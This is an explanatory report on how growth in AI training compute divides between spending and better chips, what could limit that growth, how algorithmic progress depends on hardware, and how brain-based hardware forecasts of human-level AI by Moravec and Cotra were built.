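Spending can therefore move in steps too, and these steps distort short records just as hardware steps do. An OpenAI analysis of 2012 to 2018 found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while another researcher found a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020. The first period included the jump in spending, and the second came just after it, when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues explain the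 different results by separating the two groups of systems, although they are not confident that the groups are really distinct.

A shortage can also keep good chips from AI developers. During the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. Sevilla and colleagues suggest the shortage as one reason compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for other models.

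### How much of today's growth comes from better chips

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two figures gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the observed 5. The share due to better chips, on a logarithmic scale, is

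log 1.49 ÷ log 5 = 0.173 ÷ 0.699 = 25%

The rest comes from spending on larger clusters and longer runs, because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

The close fit is partly luck, because the price-performance series starts three years after the compute trend. It also measures what all buyers of AI chips got for their money, while the other two figures describe only the largest training runs. Given the uncertainty in the price-performance series, the share from chips could be anywhere between 19% and 31%.

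An average over several years also hides how much the share varies. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data make it possible to calculate it for single years, for all AI chips together:

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in computing power sold | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2024 Q1 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× | 2% |
| 2024 Q4 to 2025 Q4 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× | 57% |

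Computing power grew more than twice as fast in the year when price-performance hardly moved, because of demand. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 even though it offered little more performance per dollar each quarter. By 2025 Blackwell had brought a step up in hardware, but spending was already too large to keep multiplying sixfold. This is only one episode, and the hardware pause didn't cause the boom. But it is the clearest recent test of the proxy, and anyone who judged the growth of AI computing power from price-performance would have been wrong about which year was faster.

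A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had computing power equal to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

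This room for growth will not last long. If the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips.

### What could end the growth in spending

The most basic limit is revenue. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. If that cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $75 billion in 2030. Developers need customers or investors to supply such sums, and Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut back sharply if the investments fail to generate revenue.

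So far, revenue has grown along with spending on computing. Epoch AI reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are closer to their financial limits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion this year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to use its savings, issue shares or borrow.

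Borrowing has grown quickly. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It expects AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank also thinks the borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, and that closer links between lenders make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

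In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI reached the more reassuring conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for data centers and chips that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are last in line for repayment.

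Both assessments can be right. Lenders are willing to lend now, but much of their confidence rests on guarantees from suppliers whose sales depend on the boom. If AI revenue disappointed, the developers and their guarantors would probably get into financial trouble at the same time. A lack of credit may therefore do little to slow spending for a while and then stop it abruptly.

Developers also can't buy electricity that the grid can't deliver. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* that the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and the agency expects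 that developers will not build them all.

Three-quarters of the increase is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or 43 gigawatts of continuous power. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the previous two years. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, more than the IEA projects AI will add worldwide by 2030. So either the projection is much too low, or OpenAI's growth in power use will slow within about two years.

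The IEA also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and **chip packaging**, the manufacturing step that joins a processor and its memory stacks into one unit. A processor can't be used for AI until it is packaged, so a packaging shortage can hold back deliveries even when chip factories have spare capacity. Shortages also raise the price of computing. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rent of a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, so each dollar of rent bought about 23% less time on the same chip.

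**Construction** adds a delay. Epoch AI finds that a data center drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build and costs about $38 billion up front. Much of the computing power arriving in 2028 therefore depends on decisions companies are making now, and a cut in spending would take a while to affect training runs. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the computing power of the largest site had grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

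Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while training compute has grown 5-fold a year. Developers can close the gap by training models for longer, using a larger share of each machine or linking several sites. But the share of a machine they use can't exceed 100%, and a training run that takes years would finish on outdated chips.

### How long the current pace can last

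Bengio and colleagues judge that training compute could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. They say five more years of 5-fold annual growth would multiply the compute of the largest models about 3,000-fold, but their summary cites forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030, which is only 2.6-fold a year over five years. They are also describing what is feasible, not what is likely, and they consider it plausible that progress will stall before 2030, for example because investment falls sharply.

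Epoch AI expects money to limit the growth of AI computing power within a few years. Total investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing power, their computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if total investment more than doubles every year, even with better chips. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

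A slowdown in spending would make chips more important. The table keeps growth in price-performance at 1.49-fold a year and varies only the growth in spending:

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Share from better chips | Years for compute to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 5.2× | 24% | 2.8 |
| 1.7× | 2.5× | 43% | 5.0 |
| 1.2× | 1.8× | 69% | 7.9 |
| No growth | 1.5× | 100% | 11.5 |

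The second row is close to the current growth in cloud companies' capital spending, about 70% a year. If spending grew only 1.2-fold a year, chips would account for about 70% of compute growth, so a hardware pause would remove most of it. The last row resembles the 1990s, when the price of a research computer had stopped falling and AI programs sped up at the same rate as chips.

Total installed computing power would respond more slowly than the table suggests. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If companies then bought the same amount of computing power every year and retired nothing, the stock would still grow by two-thirds the next year and 40% the year after.

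Price-performance might not keep growing 1.49-fold a year if spending slowed. Nvidia earns a large profit on each chip and might have to cut prices if demand weakened. That would raise price-performance for a while without any technical progress, but lower sales would leave chip companies with less money to develop the next generation.

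## How far progress in AI software depends on hardware

If spending on AI slowed, developers would get more computing power mainly from better chips, so a pause in hardware progress would stop most of the remaining growth in computing power. AI could still advance if software kept improving, because a better algorithm needs less computation for the same result. How much this would help depends on whether people can keep finding better algorithms without more computing power.

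### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet test, where its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They trained newer networks to that accuracy and counted the operations each one needed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months since 2012. Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same seven years.

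The 2019 network made 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much computation. The 44-fold result depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if Hernandez and Brown had counted only those 62.

A count of operations leaves out several kinds of progress that lower costs in dollars. Entrants in a public competition cut the cost of reaching a higher ImageNet score by a factor of 184, but the number of operations needed for that score fell only about tenfold. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip also lowered the cost.

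*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an older and broader survey published by MIRI, found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and fairly smooth from year to year. It covered chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring, two kinds of mathematical problem solving, and some machine learning. For the games, Grace estimated how much playing strength each doubling of hardware adds and credited software with the rest of the improvement. She regarded her figures as optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure the fields that are improving quickly.

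### Why estimates range from 2 to 60 times a year

Estimates for today's language models are higher and vary much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a published range of 3 to 60 for the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give one of the lowest figures, 2.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

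The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development. Most of the lower ones cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate of 3 for pretraining and estimates of 3.5 and 10 that also include later stages.

Another reason is that nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute and credit algorithms with whatever is left. Ho and colleagues use the equation

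capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share the same training recipe. They then work out how fast b rises among the leading models:

yearly algorithmic gain = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

With the average values, this is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20. When k is smaller, compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms account for more. Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in it makes a large difference to the result.

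Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs, an older network design, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

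Recent data are also poor, because developers have disclosed little about the compute behind their models since 2024. A cautious estimate for leading models is a threefold yearly gain from software. On a logarithmic scale, that is still 2.75 times as fast as the growth in AI chip price-performance, which is 49% a year. If software improves independently of hardware, chips contribute much less to AI progress than software does.

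### Does software improve on its own?

The simplest view is that people think of better methods whether or not their computers get faster. Progress in planning and scheduling software seems to support this. Hernandez and Brown describe a test that ran successive versions of commercial programs on the same 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. The programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years.

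On this view, AI would keep improving during a hardware pause because software would keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 units a year for the leading models. Progress would slow by a little less than half. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and it assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

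The planning software shows why that assumption is doubtful. The new methods worked on fixed hardware in the test, but programmers might not have found them without faster computers to experiment on.

Hanson (2013), in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, argues that they probably needed the computers. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of that. Hanson found this odd, because huge companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms by watching and copying one another. He considered four possible common causes:

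- Digital technologies may simply improve quickly, but many others don't improve this fast.
- Better programming tools may help both fields, but experts in neither give them much credit.
- Better algorithms may make each new generation of chips possible, but that isn't how the chip industry's history is usually told.
- Better hardware may let researchers test more ideas for algorithms, some of which turn out to work.

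Hanson favored the last explanation, and later added that researchers may already know of better algorithms that are only worthwhile on bigger machines. He predicted that when progress in parallel hardware slows substantially, algorithmic progress will slow by a comparable amount.

The similar rates are weaker evidence than they look, because whether they match depends on the hardware measure. In one of Hanson's examples, a production-planning problem, processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 in 15 years and algorithms a factor of 43,000, which is about 1.5 times as much on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown's result is also about 1.5 times Moore's law. But a threefold yearly gain in language models is well outside Hanson's factor of two when compared with chip price-performance, though within it when compared with training compute, which grows fivefold a year. The gains in image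 recognition fall outside that factor when compared with training compute, since Hernandez and Brown cite 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018.

The number of people working on AI has also grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading developers increased two- to threefold a year. Because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, the historical trend can't show which of them drove progress in algorithms.

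The way developers use their chips is better evidence for Hanson's explanation. The same paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Developers evidently think experiments are worth a lot of computing power. It is unclear whether they could replace some experiments with more or better researchers, and the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

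### Methods that pay off only at scale

Hanson's second mechanism, better algorithms that need bigger machines, now has experimental support. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, some LSTMs and some transformers, and measured how much compute each design needed to predict text equally well. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as the transformers at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and extending it to those of 2023 gives about 350.

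The other changes tested, such as new ways of encoding word order, gave small gains that were about the same at every size. The measured gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives an expected 21.7-fold efficiency advantage for a modern transformer over an LSTM in the small tests, but the actual advantage was only 7.9-fold.

Algorithmic progress has been much greater for large developers than for small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient for someone training at the scale of 2023's notable models. For someone training with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

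The larger figure relies on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

If the finding is right, a shortage of compute slows progress in AI software because developers can't get the full benefit of methods they already have and may overlook new ones that seem unimpressive in small experiments.

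A toy model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could affect a pause. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. At the opposite extreme, algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The table follows both versions through a pause in compute and a jump afterward, with invented numbers.

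| Stage | A | T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Early in the pause | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Late in the pause | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| After compute jumps | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Early in the pause, the two versions give the same result, so continued AI progress during a short pause can't show that software is independent of hardware. Later, progress stops in the scale-dependent version because researchers are finding methods they can't yet use. When compute quadruples, capability rises 16-fold in that version and fourfold in the other. A hardware step after a long pause could therefore raise capability much more than the added compute would on its own.

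The same paper offers another interpretation of the LSTM results. The methods researchers found may work best at large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Predictions based on past dependence on scale would then overstate how much a pause in compute growth would slow software progress. Nobody can check this yet, because leading developers have not had to work with fixed compute for long since the deep learning boom began.

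### Why AI sped up in 2024

A change in how fast AI improved provides the most useful recent test. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues, who assign a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to that difficulty. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

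Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year.

The exact date of the change is less certain. Ho and colleagues searched for a break in the trend and found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. However, their method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contain none. Separate data from the evaluator METR, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), also suggests an acceleration. Time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onward.

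Hardware trends did not predict this. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so someone who expected AI to follow chip sales would have forecast a slowdown.

Price-performance seems to match the acceleration better, though probably by coincidence. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. But even in the last quarter of 2024, Blackwell accounted for only a fifth of spending on AI chips, so the acceleration had begun before most buyers had the new hardware.

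#### Did the growing stock of chips cause it?

Developers use all the chips they have, not just the newest ones, so sales growth can slow while total computing power keeps rising quickly. Suppose companies buy 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Purchases grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two. If no chips wear out, the total rises from 1 to 7, then 22, then 59.5.

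This explains why slower sales growth did not slow AI progress, but not why progress sped up. In the example, growth in the total also slows, from 7-fold to about 3-fold and then 2.7-fold.

The index also rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so constant percentage growth in compute should bring steady progress. Using Epoch AI's data, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of natural logarithm. For compute alone to add another 8 points a year, training compute would have to grow about 17-fold a year instead of fivefold. The slope is probably too high, since it implies that fivefold growth should already have brought more than 10 points a year before reasoning models. A lower slope would require even faster growth.

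#### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. Developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning much faster than their total training compute because it started as a small share of that total. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth soon has to slow to the same rate as the total.

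If this was the main cause, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the index as rising linearly by 14 points a year, so there was no clear slowdown after two years. Developers publish little about how they divide their compute, so it is hard to tell how close they are to the limit.

#### Did longer reasoning cause it?

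Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made answers much more expensive. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase is worth about 15 points. Between September 2024 and November 2026, the faster trend added about 17 points more than the old one would have.

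By this rough calculation, the switch to reasoning could explain most of the acceleration. But a single switch should produce one jump rather than two years of steady progress, unless developers took that long to exploit it or kept adding other improvements.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably worked together, since the training is what makes long reasoning useful. The episode supports part of each view of software. A new method sped up AI just after chip price-performance had been flat for more than a year, so a hardware pause doesn't have to stop software from improving. But developers were buying far more chips throughout, and the method gave them a new way to get better results from that computing power. It would have helped less if they had had a fixed number of chips.

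### AI that helps with AI research

AI now does some of the work of improving AI, which could make software progress less dependent on human researchers. In the studies that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviews, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 4 for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The paper describes Anthropic's figure as very likely too high. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

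Faster research does not by itself make progress accelerate indefinitely, because good ideas get harder to find. The paper calculates how much AI would have to help for progress to keep speeding up with no additional researchers or chips. It multiplies three quantities:

return to research × boost to research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. The last term is the slope of 6.5. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore has to raise research output by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. Even if that gain made researchers four times as productive, the boost was only about 9%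 per point.

On these figures, AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to do without growth in hardware and staff. But this conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% boost would exceed. The boost per point also seems to be rising.

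AI systems that do research need hardware of their own, because every copy of a model runs on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the easy improvements cheaply, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while spending on human researchers continued to produce gains for longer. Running more copies was therefore a poor substitute for human researchers on that task.

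Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI could speed up research on a fixed number of chips. A more capable model can take over more research tasks, and a more efficient one does more work per chip. Acceleration requires both. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. With efficiency gains alone, research is still held up by the tasks that people have to do.

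The paper estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. At those rates, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for acceleration. The share of tasks that AI can do has been growing comfortably fast enough to meet the other condition for acceleration. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

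Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49% as a probability. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for training and experiments. If showing that a new method works takes ever larger training runs, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests, a fixed supply of chips could stall research even in the simulations where it accelerates.

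## Dating human-level AI by the computing power of the brain

Software progress is so hard to predict that some forecasters have tried to do without it. They treat the human brain as evidence of how much computing intelligence needs, then work out when a computer that powerful will be cheap. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work.
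2. Choose a price at which people would use such a machine for AI.
3. Find the year when the hardware trend reaches that speed at that price.

As a formula,

years to wait = ln(speed needed ÷ speed the chosen price buys today) ÷ g

where g is the yearly growth of price-performance in natural logarithms. The result is a date for the hardware. It is also a date for human-level AI only if the software is ready at about the same time.

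### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The best-known version uses the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, because it does something that robot vision programs also do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
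2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because the ratio depends on how much of the retina is compared with the brain. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec divided the brain's 1,500 grams by the 0.02 grams of the retina's image-processing layer and got 75,000. That layer is a fifth of the retina's thickness, so dividing by the weight of the whole retina would have given a ratio of about 15,000 and an estimate of 15 million MIPS for the brain.

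Anders Sandberg, who took part in the same 1998 exchange as Hanson, thought the retina too specialized to represent the rest of the brain. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Those ratios give 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's figure, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. Sandberg's other estimate was higher than Moravec's. He multiplied 10¹⁴ links between small groups of neurons by 100 signals a second, which gives 10 billion MIPS if each signal takes one instruction.

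Moravec defended volume as the better measure. Two small neurons take the same energy and material as one twice as large, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina's need to be thin might make it unusually efficient or unusually inefficient.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue matched Garry Kasparov with a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a three-thousandth would sound just as plausible, so the check hardly constrains the estimate.

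### Which dates did Moravec give?

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed. The table combines that account with his published texts.

| Year of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 20 years later |
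| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

People still disagree about what Moravec forecast in 1988. In an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec projects human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec (1988), *Mind Children*, however, gives 2010 as the date for the supercomputer, and only if the rate of improvement continues. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's opening forecast that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", that is, by 2038. A summary of the book gives forty years for machines to reach human equivalence, but Moravec also expected the $1,000 hardware at about that time.

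In 2004 he remembered the 1988 target as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. That is ten times the price in the book, so his recollection doesn't settle the details.

In 1999, Moravec more clearly separated the date for the hardware from the date for human-level AI. He still expected the hardware to take 30 or 40 years, but gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. So it is fair to test 2010 as a hardware forecast, but not to count it as a failed prediction of human-level AI.

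### How far an error moves the date

If the brain needs ten times as much computing as a forecaster thought, the date moves back by

ln 10 ÷ g = 2.30 ÷ g

A doubling time of 1.5 years means g = ln 2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.46, so the delay is 5.0 years. The table also shows the delay for a 10,000-fold error, the ratio of Sandberg's highest figure to the lowest.

| Price-performance doubles every | g | Delay for a tenfold error | Delay for a 10,000-fold error |
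|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 years | 0.46 | 5.0 years | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | 0.28 | 8.3 years | 33 years |
| 3.6 years | 0.19 | 12 years | 48 years |

When hardware improves quickly, even a very bad estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date of human-level AI by only a decade or two. The same error shifts the date by much more when progress slows. The last row matches the growth that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics chips between 2015 and 2022.

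The choice of price has the same effect. Moravec's two machines in 1988 differ in price by a factor of 10,000 and in date by about 20 years, which matches the second row. Between 1974 and 1998 he raised his brain estimate 100-fold and cut the price from a few billion dollars to $1,000. At a doubling time of 1.5 years, these changes add about 42 years, which is roughly how far his date moved, from 1984 to the 2020s. Most of that shift came from the lower price, which he chose because he had given up hope that anyone would pay for a large machine.

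The growth rate matters most when the gap is large. Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 had to become a million times more powerful to match the brain, which takes 20 doublings. That would take 20 years if power doubled every year, 30 years if it doubled every 1.5 years, and 50 years if it doubled every 2.5 years. He wrote that price-performance had doubled every year in the 1990s, but his forecast of 30 or 40 years "at the present pace" fits a doubling time of 18 to 24 months.

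AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used ranges instead of single values. It estimated the brain's computing power at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, based on how fast the brain moves information. It assumed that a person costs about $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years, so a machine could cost $2.6 million and still compete. This is 2,600 times Moravec's price, a gap that would take 17 years to close at a doubling time of 1.5 years.

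Dividing speed by price gives a target for human-level hardware of 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.3 to 30 billion. At the slowest growth rate considered, 16% a year, hardware could have reached the target as early as 14 years before 2017 or as late as 41 years after. AI Impacts combined the full probability distributions and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

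### Cotra's change from running a brain to training a model

A computer powerful enough to run a human-level AI is of little use until someone has developed the AI. Moravec recognized this in 1998. He expected factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power to train programs, which manufacturers would then copy into robots. But his predicted dates covered only the robot's own computer.

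Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the main cost. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and estimated how much training compute such a system would need with the algorithms of 2020. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* summarizes her six reference points, or anchors:

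- **Lifetime:** the computation a person's brain performs while growing up.
- **Evolution:** the computation that took place in evolution between the first animals with neurons and humans.
- **Three neural networks:** the cost of training a network that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs. They differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well.
- **Genome:** the cost of training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome contains.

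The amount of computation needed for training depends heavily on how long each example lasts. Suppose a network performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and has to learn from a trillion examples. Training takes 10²⁶ operations if each example lasts a second, and almost 10³¹ if each lasts a day. Cotra's combined distribution gave noticeable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

To turn this into dates, Cotra forecast three trends:

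| Input | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32× |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years up to 1% of GDP | 1.41× |
| Algorithms | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.26× to 1.41× |

The three growth rates add up to about 0.90 a year in natural logarithms after 2025, with hardware contributing less than a third. A tenfold error in the compute requirement therefore moves the date by only about 2.6 years, compared with 8.3 years if only hardware improves. This difference shrinks once spending reaches its cap, which would happen in the early 2040s at these rates.

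According to *Biological Anchors*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

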